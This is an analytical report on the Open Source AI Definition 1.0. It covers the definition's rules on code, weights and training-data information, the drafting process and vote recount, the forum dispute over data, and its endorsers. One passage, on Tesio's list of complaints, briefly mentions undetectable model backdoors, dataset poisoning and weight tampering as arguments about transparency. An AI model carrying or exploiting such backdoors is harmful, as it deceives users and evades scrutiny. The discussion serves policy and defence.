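# Who endorsed the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 and who withheld support

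## What the definition requires and how it was drafted

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets out what the makers of an AI system have to release, and on what terms, before the system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 and invited organizations and individuals to endorse it. Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI, the Linux company SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation endorsed it. The Free Software Foundation, the Software Freedom Conservancy and many developers of the Debian operating system did not. They object mainly to the rule that makers must describe the data they trained the system on but need not publish it.

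*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls the definition an influential reference point in a field that has not agreed on one. One of the paper's 23 authors works for OSI. Version 1.0 is still the current text, and OSI has since hosted the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

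### Open source before AI

OSI was founded in 1998 and mainly deals with software licences. A program's author holds its copyright, so other people may copy or change it only under a licence. OSI checks the licence's terms against the Open Source Definition (OSD), which it derived from guidelines that Debian had written for its own use. OSI's page *The Open Source Definition* (2006) lists ten criteria. A licence must let anyone sell the program or give it away, must allow modified versions, and must not exclude any person, group or field of work. A licence that bans commercial use or use in genetic research therefore fails.

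One criterion requires a program to come with its source code, the text that programmers write and read, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately scrambled code does not count. This makes open source easy to check in practice, because a program qualifies if its source code is available and its licence is on OSI's list.

Machine learning does not fit this scheme well. Engineers write the code that trains a model, but the model's behaviour depends on its parameters (the most important are called weights), which are numbers computed from data during training. A licence on the code does not cover the weights or the data. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director during the drafting, recalled in OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024) that his staff at first could not say what the "program" was in an AI system, let alone which form of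 it people would prefer to modify.

Companies were already using the label. Meta released its Llama 2 model in July 2023 under a licence that shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model to improve other language models. Commentators concluded that Llama 2 was open source in name only, according to *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, an analysis on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer.

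A definition became urgent because the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, was to exempt open-source AI from some of its duties, and lawmakers had no settled definition to work from. In early 2023 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) proposed a long consultation that would end in 2025, modelled on the one behind version 3 of the GNU General Public License. OSI writes in its report on the process that its partners all thought this was too slow. They feared that the term would lose its meaning, or that EU regulators would define it without asking the people who build open-source software.

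### The text of version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative based the definition on four freedoms from the free software movement. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. Some developers release models under licences that prohibit harmful uses such as discrimination or defamation. These models do not qualify because their licences restrict use.

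To exercise these freedoms, people need the preferred form for modifying the system. For machine learning, this form consists of code, parameters and what OSI calls data information.

The definition requires the complete code, under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). This includes the programs that processed and filtered the data, the training code with the settings used, the testing code, and the code that runs the finished model. The requirement goes further than the rule for software, which doesn't require anyone to supply the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program). OSI justifies the difference in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* by arguing that compilers are standardized and training code is not.

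The parameters must be available under OSI-approved "terms". OSI avoided the word "licence" because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. The definition lists snapshots from intermediate stages of training only as an example of what a developer might include.

The same requirements apply to anyone who releases only a model or its weights and calls the release open source. An open-weights release, which provides the parameters without the data information and training code, therefore does not meet the definition, even under the most permissive licence.

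Data information is the disputed part. The general standard is that a skilled person must be able to build a "substantially equivalent" system from it. The makers must supply:

1. a complete description of all the training data, including data they cannot share: where it came from, what it covers, how they obtained and selected it, how they labelled it, and how they processed and filtered it;
2. a list of all the publicly available data and where to get it;
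3. a list of all the data obtainable from third parties and where to get it, including data that costs money.

OSI tightened this wording late. Under draft 0.0.8, from May 2024, a skilled person had to be able to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data", a phrase OSI later removed. In the first release candidate (RC1), OSI asked for "a detailed description" of the data. It changed this to "the complete description" in the second (RC2) and kept that wording in 1.0.

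The definition contains no test for whether two systems are substantially equivalent, so readers have to rely on examples from the Open Source Initiative (OSI). OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about draft 0.0.8, gives the example of a system trained on posts that its maker licensed directly from Reddit. The system would qualify if another developer could build a substantially equivalent one with Reddit posts from an existing public collection, even if the posts were different.

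Still, the "data information" requirement is more demanding than its name suggests. The analysis on Wolters Kluwer's blog calls it "rather expansive" and notes that it has no exception for trade secrets. The AI Act requires less, obliging providers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training content.

### Four classes of data

OSI explains the rule by sorting training data into classes according to what the law allows people to do with it.

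- Open data is data that anyone may copy, modify and pass on. OSI's answers state that the makers must share it.
- Public data is data that others can inspect for as long as it stays online, such as web pages. The makers must give full details of where to find it. Links die, which is one reason for requiring a description as well.
- Obtainable data is data that others can get from a third party, perhaps for a fee. Again the makers must disclose where.
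- Unshareable data is data that the makers cannot lawfully or properly pass on, such as personal medical information. The makers must describe it in detail.

OSI's explanation of the definition does not match the text of 1.0. The text does not require anyone to hand over data of any class, since all three parts of data information are descriptions or lists. Yet OSI says in its answers that open data "must be shared", and it includes all legally shareable data in the preferred form for modification. When OSI introduced the new wording in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, it similarly wrote that all the training data "needs to be shared and disclosed". The difference hardly matters for data already on a public server, because a link is enough. It matters for a company that assembled its own dataset and could lawfully release it but would rather not. Under OSI's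 explanation, that company has to publish the dataset, although the text alone seems to require only a thorough description.

OSI's reasons for accepting a description of training data instead of the data itself are mostly legal. Laws that permit training on copyrighted material often do not permit sharing it, and the rules differ between countries. OSI often cites the Pile, the text collection used to train EleutherAI's Pythia models, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement in the United States but appears to be legal to share in Japan. OSI asks whether Pythia would be open source only in Japan if publishing the data were compulsory. Some training methods, such as federated learning, also leave the data where it is and never produce a dataset to publish.

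### A medical model

OSI cites medicine more often than any other field. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans, using a public image collection, scans bought from a data company, and its own patients' records. The patients agreed that the hospital could use their records to develop the model, but not that it could publish them online.

To call the model open source, the hospital must publish:

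- the weights, under terms that let anyone use them for anything, including commercially;
- all the code, from the scripts that cleaned the scans to the program that runs the finished model;
- the name and location of the public image collection;
- the name of the data company's set and where to buy it;
- a full description of the patient records: which patients and years they cover, how the hospital chose them, who marked the tumours and by what procedure, and what it filtered out.

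The developer may withhold the patient records themselves and need not supply the commercial scans, which others must buy. But it must disclose how it selected and labelled the data, and it may not restrict the model to research.

According to OSI's answers, the purpose is to let a second hospital assemble an identically structured dataset from its own patients and train its own version. A developer with no patients could drop the private records and retrain on the public images. It is hard to say whether either result would be "substantially equivalent". The second hospital's patients may be older, or its scanners different, and the definition doesn't specify how close the two models have to be. An outsider also cannot check the first hospital's description against its records.

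### From a podcast to a board vote

The project began in July 2022 with a podcast series, *Deep Dive: AI*, in which OSI interviewed lawyers, researchers and security experts about what open source could mean for AI. Four panel discussions followed that October. At the start of 2023 OSI had two full-time staff. It held its first meeting on a definition in San Francisco in June 2023 and a series of 18 webinars in September. It then hired a consultancy, Do Big Good, to run what it called a co-design process: workshops, volunteer working groups, online town halls and a public forum. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of it.

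OSI's board had meanwhile set three conditions. The definition had to be finished by October 2024. It had to have the support of developers, deployers and end users of AI, and of "subjects", the people whom AI decisions affect. It also had to come with examples of real systems that would qualify. On its process page, OSI quantified the second condition as at least two supporters from each of six stakeholder groups for RC1, and at least five from each for the stable version.

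The third condition was directly relevant to the data rule. A definition that no existing system met would have failed that condition, and Pythia, one of the most open language models, was trained on a dataset of doubtful legality.

Workshop participants in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa settled the wording of the four freedoms in late 2023. In February 2024 four working groups, each studying one AI system, voted on which components to require, and OSI incorporated the results into draft 0.0.6 in March. OSI published three more numbered drafts between April and August. It had planned the first release candidate (RC1) for the end of June but published it in early October, which left less than four weeks for comments on the new data wording before the deadline. On 10 and 11 October, 18 specialists met in Paris to discuss how to design, license and regulate training data. Their recommendations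 went into a separate white paper, and the definition's release did not depend on it.

The board voted in Raleigh on 27 October 2024. According to the minutes of the Open Source Initiative (2024), nine members were present and two, Catharina Maracke and Josh Berkus, were absent. Carlo Piana, the chair, moved the resolution, Tracy Hinds seconded it, and all the others approved. The papers the board had asked for included a record of objections and disagreement. OSI announced the definition the next day at All Things Open, a conference in the same city.

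### The trial on 13 systems

To find its positive examples, OSI asked volunteers in 2024 to test the draft on systems whose makers described them as open. OSI originally aimed to cover about ten systems, according to *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, a post on its forum. The list grew to 13, and most reviews took place in May.

Five models passed: Pythia, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

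These results are weaker than they look. Most of the volunteers never finished their reviews, because they could not find the documents they needed to tell whether a component was available and on what terms. OSI's report gives no outcome for three of the 13 systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking), and it gives an outcome for StarCoder2 but lists no reviewer. LLM360 certified itself, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. Falcon changed category. When draft 0.0.8 was current, OSI wrote that Falcon would fail under any licence because its makers did not share data information.

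OSI also wanted the trial to show whether a definition that did not require the dataset would include Pythia and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama, so it was not a neutral test of the data rule. The result was the one OSI had hoped for. But the volunteers used drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, written before OSI began to require a complete description of the data, so a pass in May 2024 does not establish that a system meets version 1.0.

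OSI says the results are "not certifications of any kind". It took the missing documents as a reason to keep approving licences rather than individual AI systems, since only a system's makers are well placed to list its components and their legal terms.

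## The dispute over training data on OSI's forum

Under the definition, developers may describe their training data instead of publishing it because of how OSI interpreted a vote that volunteers held in February 2024. People argued about training data on OSI's public forum, discuss.opensource.org, from early that year until the definition's release in October. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, had taken up the issue by 2022, when he was a guest on an OSI podcast episode about why Debian would not distribute AI models any time soon.

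### Rebuilding and comparing models

In the thread *Training data access*, Zhou argued that a model released without its training data stays under the control of whoever trained it. Other people can adjust the finished model but cannot rebuild it, so they depend on the original developer for the next version.

His main example was ResNet-50, an image-classification network that researchers train on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If someone changes the network's design and gets better results, they have to train both versions on the same photographs to know that the design caused the improvement. Zhou later made the same point about Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose weights OpenAI released under an open-source licence without most of the recordings used to train it.

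Another participant replied that people already improve models whose training data they have never seen. Many had built on Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral. The same participant noted that developers measure improvement on evaluation data, not training data. That is true, but it doesn't answer Zhou, because evaluation data can show that one model performs better than another, while finding out why requires the training data. Researchers need that explanation, even if people who only want a better product often don't. The definition's standard of a "substantially equivalent" system does little to help researchers, because it allows the rebuilt system to use different data.

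Zhou expected a retrained model only to perform about as well as the original, not to copy it exactly, because different graphics processors give slightly different results. A participant in a later thread about draft 0.0.9 agreed that byte-for-byte reproduction was neither achievable nor necessarily useful.

Zhou also did not demand open licences for the data, which he thought would rule out perhaps 99% of existing models. He favoured "open access", meaning that anyone could download the original data anonymously, free of charge and without registering. ImageNet, his own example, fails this test because it is for academic use only and people have to apply for it or sign an agreement. He admitted that he had no good wording for such cases.

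Richard Fontana, a former member of OSI's board, found a more serious problem. Suppose two companies train models on the same photographs from Flickr. One publishes the dataset and ignores any claims the photographers might have. The other believes that training is lawful but that publishing the photographs would infringe copyright, so it keeps its dataset private. Under an open-access rule, only the first company's model could be open source, and only because that company accepted more legal risk. A rule requiring a description of the data would treat both companies the same.

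Redistribution is also a problem. A participant in *Training data access* pointed out that everyone who shipped a program containing the model would have to keep the dataset available, much as a distributor of GPL software must supply the source code. A link to someone else's server may stop working. Another participant asked whether giving a friend the graphics program Blender on a USB stick would require including the data behind its image-cleaning model. Zhou accepted that the data could be stored elsewhere.

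Much of this disagreement is about whether training data is like source code. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, one critic compared the weights to a compiled program, and the data and code together to its source. On this view, nobody would call a program open source if its makers kept two libraries secret, however well they documented them. The opposing view is that source code describes a program completely, in a form people can read, whereas training data does not reveal the logic of a model's decisions. The analogy also breaks down because people constantly modify weights directly but rarely do that to a compiled program.

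### How the working groups voted

Stefano Maffulli, OSI's director, thought months of abstract debate about data had made no progress, so he used the vote to try to resolve it. The four working groups examined Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM (an open-science language model), and OpenCV (a computer vision library). OSI lists 32 working group members. Zhou was in the Llama 2 group, along with two Meta employees.

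The members worked from a list of components in the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project. For each component they marked which of the four freedoms it was necessary for, so one member could give a component up to four votes. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good, the consultancy running the process, then added up the votes and graded each component against the average number of votes per component:

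- at least twice the average: "required";
- from one and a half times to twice the average: "likely required";
- from the average to one and a half times the average: "maybe required";
- below the average: "likely not required" or "not required".

Joyce published the outcome in *Report on working group recommendations*. It listed the model's architecture, its parameters and the code for training and running it as "required", and the code that prepares the data as "likely required". Training datasets were only "maybe required", as were testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper.

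Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, asked which of the middle grades would count as required. Joyce answered that draft 0.0.6 required everything graded "likely required" or higher, because the votes dropped noticeably below that grade. The draft therefore did not require training data.

Fontana and a participant called Aspie96 asked why OSI was studying Llama 2, whose licence could never qualify, instead of one of Mistral's openly licensed models. Maffulli replied that licences did not matter at this stage and that the four groups had voted very similarly anyway.

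### The September recount

The vote came up again in late September 2024, when Sam Johnston disputed the official figures in OSI's *We heard you* thread. *The Open Source AI Definition What the Critics Say* (Gall, 2024) identifies Johnston as an AI leader at the volunteer research lab Kwaai. Nick Vidal of OSI put the total for training datasets at 20 votes, but Johnston went back to the groups' own reports and counted 28.

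| Group | Members listed | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenCV | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

The BLOOM group's eight members gave this component 11 votes, and the Llama 2 group's eight members gave it three.

The two totals differed because members of the Llama 2 group could also vote −1, for "not necessary". Joyce dropped that option for the other groups because it complicated the voting, but OSI still subtracted the negative votes from everyone's total, in effect letting the Llama 2 group cancel votes that other groups had cast. Nick Vidal conceded that Johnston's analysis was correct, said that the negative votes should count as zero, and apologized. OSI later reported that it had removed them, recounted the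 votes and got the same results.

Johnston went further and claimed that merging training data with testing data would add four votes and lift the component to "required". By his own figures, the merger would only lift it from "maybe required" to "likely required". The totals he published in *We heard you* for 27 components average 19.6 votes, which puts the threshold for "likely required" at 29.4 and for "required" at 39.2. Training data has 28 votes and would have 32 after the merger. That would still have been enough to make it a requirement, because draft 0.0.6 also demanded the "likely required" components.

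But the result depends on which other rows one merges. Johnston's list spreads the code for training, validation and testing over four rows, while OSI's published results use one. Merging those four rows too raises the average to 22, which makes 32 votes "maybe required" again. OSI is therefore right that correcting the mistake did not change the grade, though the outcome was fragile, as Johnston says. Two more votes for training data would have raised its grade. OSI says it set the cutoff arbitrarily, to test what would happen if the definition did not require the data.

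A deeper flaw is that the scoring adds up votes across the four freedoms, although a system must grant all four to meet the definition. A component that all 32 members called essential for studying a system, but for nothing else, would have scored 32 and missed the "required" grade. This puts training data at a disadvantage, since more than half its votes were for study.

The numbers show a divided group. Fifteen of the 32 listed members considered the data necessary for studying a system, and only six considered it necessary for modifying one, though some listed members may not have voted. Zacchiroli, who had voted to require data for both purposes, wrote in *We heard you* that the members had split about evenly and that OSI should stop attributing its decision to a consensus among them. He considered leaving the data out a political decision that OSI was entitled to make. Maffulli agreed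 that there had been no consensus. He said the process was meant to be inclusive, not democratic, and that the split had merely supplied a working hypothesis.

Some critics blamed Meta. Johnston reported that Meta's lawyer in the Llama 2 group had voted every time against requiring data. By his own count, though, Zacchiroli, who wanted the data published, had cast more negative votes across all components than the rest of the group combined (49 to 43). Training data remained "maybe required" even without the negative votes, so Meta's votes did not decide the matter.

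### The open-access compromise

Around the same time, in *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, Vidal announced an addition to OSI's published answers. He wrote that developers with the right to share their data must do so, and that this had been the rule since early in the process. Zhou was surprised but thought it was a step in the right direction. Giacomo Tesio, who posted as Shamar, pointed out that the same answers still allowed unshareable data, and asked which of the two statements was false.

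The claim about the past was wrong, at least for the draft in force at the time. Johnston noticed that the checklist for draft 0.0.9 required only one of four items: the datasets, a research paper, a technical report or a data card. A developer could therefore meet it with just a data card, which is a short summary of a dataset. Vidal promised that the main text would become more rigorous. It did, but OSI never added an explicit duty to share.

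Johnston proposed requiring access to the datasets under "any license or unlicensed", a phrase he took from the Model Openness Framework. He wanted the data at a web address that required no login, so that a script could check that it was still there. In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* he argued that this would remove most of the objections overnight, including his own. He compared the proposal to Debian's 2022 decision to allow proprietary firmware in its installer after years of trying to keep it out.

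The compromise deals well with a case that had stumped another participant. A developer wants to share everything used to train a model, but the training data includes satellite images that anyone can download free from a government server and nobody may redistribute. The model would fail a rule that required openly licensed data, but it would pass under Johnston's rule because other people can download the same images.

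It would not have satisfied everyone who wanted the data. One supporter of a "publicly available" minimum warned that Debian still could not host such datasets, because public availability gives no right to redistribute them. Fontana's objection about legal risk and the problem of disappearing datasets also remain. Pythia, whose dataset went offline after a copyright complaint, would fail a check like Johnston's.

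Karsten Wade, who had reviewed the model Grok in OSI's trial, suggested a label instead. His *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]* would have called a system "OSAI D-" if its makers opened everything else but could not release the data for reasons beyond their control. Zacchiroli hoped for tiers like these. Johnston preferred a single standard but would have accepted a name like "Open Source AI Lite". A participant in an earlier thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, liked the idea of levels in principle but thought them too complex to administer. A later version of Wade's proposal would have required either the dataset or the raw material plus the code that turns it into the dataset. OSI adopted none of these proposals.

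### Tesio's list

In October, Tesio collected the open complaints about the second release candidate in *List of unaddressed issues of OSAID RC2*. By one reader's count, more than half of them concerned access to the training data.

The most alarming entry concerns hidden backdoors, which make a model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Tesio noted that cryptographers had proved that people can plant backdoors nobody can detect. He argued that compulsory publication of the data would solve this, but it would solve only part of the problem. If someone corrupts a model by adding bad examples to the dataset, other people need the dataset to look for them. But a developer can also alter the weights after training, which leaves the published data clean. Retraining the model and getting different weights would not prove tampering, because two honest training runs do not produce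 identical weights either.

Some of his other points have little to do with publishing the data and are harder to dismiss. He argued that accepting data that others can obtain only for a fee turns the four freedoms into privileges for the rich. He also complained that OSI had not explained what "substantially equivalent" means. OSI released version 1.0 less than three weeks later without excluding such data or explaining the term.

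### Complaints about moderation

Tesio, posting as Shamar on Mastodon, also claimed that anyone who proposed a workable way of publishing training data "will be silenced". Johnston wrote in *The Missing Third Leg* that he had been asked to contribute less, and less often. Tesio said that Vidal had closed a proposal similar to the open-access compromise.

The moderators gave a different account in *We heard you*, saying first that a recent increase in repetitive posts might be limiting the depth and variety of the discussion. They listed the concerns they had heard, beginning with the availability of training data, and asked members to add new ones briefly and leave room for others. Another reply from OSI's side, in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, described the forum as one part of a much wider consultation and asked people to take a breath.

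OSI did try to cut the argument short. In March, Maffulli had called for an end to the thread *Training data access* because it had strayed from its original question, although Zhou was able to post there again afterwards. But saying that OSI silenced its critics would overstate what the public threads show. Johnston's long posts are still there, his recount led to an apology, and he apologized in turn for pushing so hard. Tesio published his list after the moderators had asked for restraint. OSI's report to its board includes both the demand for open data and the charge that the process was unfair. However, deleted posts would leave little trace, and the forum now shows Johnston's account in places as an anonymous number, without an explanation.

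According to heise's *AI definition*, Julia Ferraioli, a long-standing member, resigned from OSI over the behaviour of some other members and the tone of the process.

### OSI's reasons for not requiring the data

Maffulli gave OSI's central reason at a conference in September 2024. A post titled *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study* quotes him as saying that data is essential for understanding a system but is not the "preferred form" for modifying it. The six votes for "modify" give him some support, as does the fact that people who adapt a model usually start from its weights and train them a little further on their own data. Even within Debian, a contributor argued in *A Different Take on AI* (2025) that the model is often the preferred form, and that insisting on data would help large companies and drive out small contributors.

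Whether people can modify a model without its training data depends on the change. When OSI announced the first release candidate, it said that people without the data could fix security issues, improve a model's behaviour and remove bias. OSI had also suggested that they could take out the non-public data and retrain on the rest. A critic replied that nobody can remove items from a dataset they don't have. They can train a new model on the public part, if they can still find it, but they can't take out one bad source and keep everything else the same. Maffulli's argument also supports the objection about study. If data is essential for understanding a system, a system without it offers less than the freedom to study set out in the definition.

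OSI also points to copyright and privacy law, which often forbid sharing the data. A participant in *Training data access* added that open source has always depended partly on the limits of copyright, and saw no reason for AI developers to give up fair use, the US doctrine that may permit much of today's training. A participant in a January 2025 Debian mailing-list discussion disputed the privacy argument by citing Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of more than 33,000 hours of recorded speech, much of it labeled with the speakers' age, sex and accent. Common Voice shows that people will donate personal data when asked, but that doesn't help a hospital whose patients never agreed to publication.

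These legal obstacles explain why a developer cannot share the data, but they don't establish that the resulting model should count as open source. Programmers also sign contracts that prevent them from publishing code, and OSI does not call their programs open source as a result. Some people on the forum accepted that models with unshareable data would not count as open source, and said that open source might not suit every use of AI.

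The remaining worry is that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche. Maffulli wanted independent developers to be able to build powerful systems in every field, including medicine, and to compete with corporations that already have all the data they want. The worry is justified if the rule requires openly licensed data. Aspie96 pointed out that even Pythia would fail such a rule, because its dataset contained material without an open licence.

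The argument is much weaker against the open-access compromise. Only five models passed OSI's trial, so few qualify already. Maffulli himself reported that developers in the trial who released their training and data-processing code also released their datasets. If that holds generally, requiring access would exclude few of the language models that now qualify. The requirement would mainly hurt models like Pythia and the medical systems that OSI hopes people will build.

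## Who endorsed the definition, and on what terms

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began collecting endorsements in 2024, while people on its forum were still arguing about the data rule. In its first call, *Endorse the Open Source AI Definition*, OSI asked for support for draft 0.0.9. It offered to add each supporter's name and affiliation to the press release for the first release candidate (RC1), and promised to check with them again if the text changed before then. On the RC1 page, OSI made the same offer for the version 1.0 press release. People could sign as individuals, for an institution, or both.

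OSI's board had decided to release the definition only if it had support from developers, deployers, end users and "subjects" (people affected by AI decisions).

Because OSI collected signatures on several drafts, supporters did not all approve the same text. Kaiyuanshe, a Chinese open-source community, wrote that it supported RC1. In its launch announcement, the Open Source Initiative (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, praising a rule under which a skilled person could recreate the system "using the same or similar data", but OSI had already dropped that phrase from RC1. The mismatch probably did little harm, since the later changes required developers to describe their data more fully, and Mozilla wanted more disclosure.

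### The launch list

When the Open Source Initiative launched version 1.0, it listed 21 institutions and 13 individuals as supporters. It grouped the institutions as follows (an "OSPO", or open-source program office, manages an organization's open-source work).

| OSI's category | Endorsers at launch | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | EleutherAI, Common Crawl, George Washington University OSPO, LLM360, LINAGORA, Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (Accra) | 6 |
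| Deployers | Mozilla Foundation, Mercado Libre, SUSE, Kaiyuanshe, Eclipse Foundation | 5 |
| End users | Bloomberg, Open Infrastructure Foundation, DINUM (the French government's digital directorate), Nextcloud, sysarmy | 5 |
| Subjects | Digital Public Goods Alliance, OpenForum Europe | 2 |
| Academia | Carnegie Mellon University OSPO, Georgia Tech OSPO, Washington University OSPO | 3 |
| Individuals | George C. G. Barbosa, Ignatius Ezeani, Kevin Harerimana, Seo-Young Isabelle Hwang, Sayash Kapoor, Percy Liang, Victor Lu, Tlamelo Makati, Arvind Narayanan, Cailean Osborne, Felix Reda, Shuji Sado, Stefano Zacchiroli | 13 |

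This list falls short of OSI's target of five endorsers from each of six stakeholder groups. Only two institutions are listed as representing subjects, and the list has no category for licence creators or regulators, which are two of the six groups. Some of the 13 individuals may fill these gaps, but OSI did not sort them by group. The board's condition set no minimum number of endorsers, so the shortfall did not stop the vote.

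The two "subjects", the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe, are also a strange choice. OSI's examples of subjects are people refused a loan and artists or writers affected by AI, along with their advocates. The two organizations do policy work to promote open technology, and they don't especially represent people refused loans.

Large AI companies are missing from the list of endorsers, though not all of them refused. Some companies told OSI that they never had the chance to take an official position. Their employees had taken part as volunteers, and the drafting moved too fast for them to get their superiors to approve a statement.

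### The list in 2026

In July 2026, the *Endorser organizations* list from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had 177 entries. Five people appeared twice, which leaves 172 endorsers, fewer than half of whom left a statement. Osborne and Reda, who were on the launch list, were no longer listed, and neither was Washington University's office. OSI gives no reason.

Despite its title, the page is mostly a list of people. OSI gives each person's employer or other affiliation, if they provided one, but does not mark who signed on the employer's behalf. Readers could therefore easily conclude that Mastercard, Fidelity Investments, GitLab, Samsung and Princeton University all endorsed the definition. Samsung and Princeton probably did not, because at launch OSI listed Hwang (of Samsung) and Narayanan and Kapoor (both of Princeton) as individuals. Another entry gives Texas Tech University as the affiliation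 of someone called Skitzscythe. OSI's 2025 figures, "20+" organizations and "100+" individuals, describe the endorsers better than the title does.

Carnegie Mellon University has its own entry in the list of endorsers, with no individual named. However, its *CMU OSAID Statement* (2024) expresses the support of 18 named faculty and staff members, ten of them from the university's libraries, and does not commit the university.

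Other entries are clearly endorsements by organizations. CNLL, which represents French open-source companies, says its board decided unanimously to endorse the definition. Similar associations in Germany and Portugal also signed, as did their European umbrella body, APELL, and a council of university libraries in Ontario. None of them was on the launch list, so institutional support grew after October 2024.

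Individual supporters did not always win an institution's endorsement. Merlijn Sebrechts of Ghent University, who had reviewed a model for OSI's trial, asked the governing boards of the Linux distribution Ubuntu to endorse the definition in January 2025. His thread, *Should we endorse the Open Source AI Definition?* (Sebrechts, 2025), shows that he asked again in March, when a new technical board took office. As of July 2026, OSI's list of endorsers includes Sebrechts but not Ubuntu.

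### Whether Ai2 signed

OSI lists the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as an endorser of the definition, along with EleutherAI and the Eclipse Foundation. The list is on OSI's introductory page, which survives in a copy from May 2025 titled *What's Open Source AI?*. Ai2's endorsement would be valuable because it makes OLMo, one of the five models that passed OSI's trial, and publishes its training data.

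Yet Ai2 is not on the launch list, and the July 2026 list includes neither the institute nor anyone who names it as their employer. There is no statement from Ai2 and no signing date. OSI may have confused passing the trial with endorsing the definition, or Ai2 may have given its support privately or withdrawn it later. Without a signature, Ai2 should not count as an endorser.

Public comments by Ai2's staff, if anything, point the other way. Three days after the launch, Ai2 released a video of team members discussing openness. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) quotes one of them as saying that "every part of the pipeline has to be open". That is one employee's opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that lets developers withhold their data.

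### Firm support

Some endorsers had no reservations. LLM360, whose models Amber and CrystalCoder passed the trial, called the definition "meaningful, reasonable, and holistic". Open Source Group Japan, chaired by Shuji Sado, fully supported it as a key standard. So did Common Crawl, which collects web pages that many developers use as training data. EleutherAI thought it would serve independent researchers and make the largest developers more transparent.

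Many of the shorter statements are complaints about openwashing, the practice of calling a restricted product open. The head of the open-source association OW2 wrote that many people in AI "cheat" with false claims to be open source. Several small software firms wanted an independent standard for the same reason. Most of these endorsers don't mention training data.

Sebrechts explained this kind of support best when he told Ubuntu's boards that by endorsing, they would affirm that the current text was a good step and that OSI had the authority to write and improve it. He preferred an imperfect definition from OSI to letting every company decide for itself what open-source AI means. Someone could hold this view and still dislike the data rule, so a signature is weak evidence of agreement with that rule.

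A few statements aren't about the definition. Hwang described joining video calls at two in the morning in her pajamas. Rasim Sen, a member of the OpenCV working group, wrote that he looked forward to seeing the release version, which he evidently had not yet read. OSI's report to its board presents both remarks as feedback on the drafting process, but the endorsers' page presents them as statements of support.

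### Support with reservations

The better-known endorsers tended to be more careful. Mozilla's Bdeir granted that the treatment of training data "may not be a perfect place to be", but argued that a purer standard that no developer would meet could backfire. In *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*, Mozilla endorsed the definition as a step forward, expected it to need refinement, and called a yes-or-no definition just one of several approaches. Mozilla was also working with EleutherAI on norms that would make open datasets more common. It seems to have regarded the data rule as a concession to current conditions that should be tightened as more open data became available.

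Ai2, however, was already releasing language models with their training data, so Bdeir's worry about a standard nobody meets is overstated. A stricter rule would have been a problem for Mozilla's partner EleutherAI because of Pythia's missing dataset.

Bloomberg backed OSI's "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition" and hoped that a common framework would follow, so it supported having a definition more than it supported this one. Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was glad that the definition requires developers to publish their complete code for data processing, which he considers the main driver of a model's quality. He reserved judgment on the rest until people had tried to apply the definition to real models.

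Liang's point is a good defence of the data rule. If filtering and cleaning matter most, a developer who publishes the code for those steps has given away much of what makes its model good, even without the data. But if other people cannot obtain comparable raw data, they can learn from the code how the developer worked but cannot do the same.

OpenForum Europe thought that parts of the text needed further work but that it already handled the main real-world cases. It especially welcomed the definition's classification of systems as either open source or not, because it thought degrees of openness would blur the question of whether people have the four freedoms. Yann Lechelle, who runs the French AI company Probabl, by contrast, endorsed the definition partly because he thought it left room for initiatives that grade how open each component is. Both readings are possible because OSI's text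 is all-or-nothing but doesn't prevent others from publishing a scale alongside it.

Germany's Open Source Business Alliance went further and endorsed a rule that the definition does not contain. In its statement, the alliance calls the availability of training data "a central aspect" of the OSAID and says the data must be available in a form that lets others understand the model and, if necessary, reproduce it. Where the law prevents this, the alliance believes developers may publish synthetic or aggregated datasets with detailed documentation, although version 1.0 does not mention such substitutes.

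The alliance may have relied on OSI's explanations, where OSI says developers must share open data, or it may have described the definition it wanted. Either way, the alliance signed in support of a stricter rule. It added that fully open data would be better still, though often impractical.

### An endorser with a stricter standard

The Digital Public Goods Alliance has done the most to show where it disagrees. It keeps a registry of software, datasets and AI systems that are open and help to meet the United Nations' development goals, and it decides what to admit under its own standard. At the launch, its chief executive, Liv Marte Nordhaug, welcomed OSI's "stewardship" of a complex process and promised to build on the work, but she did not say she agreed with the text.

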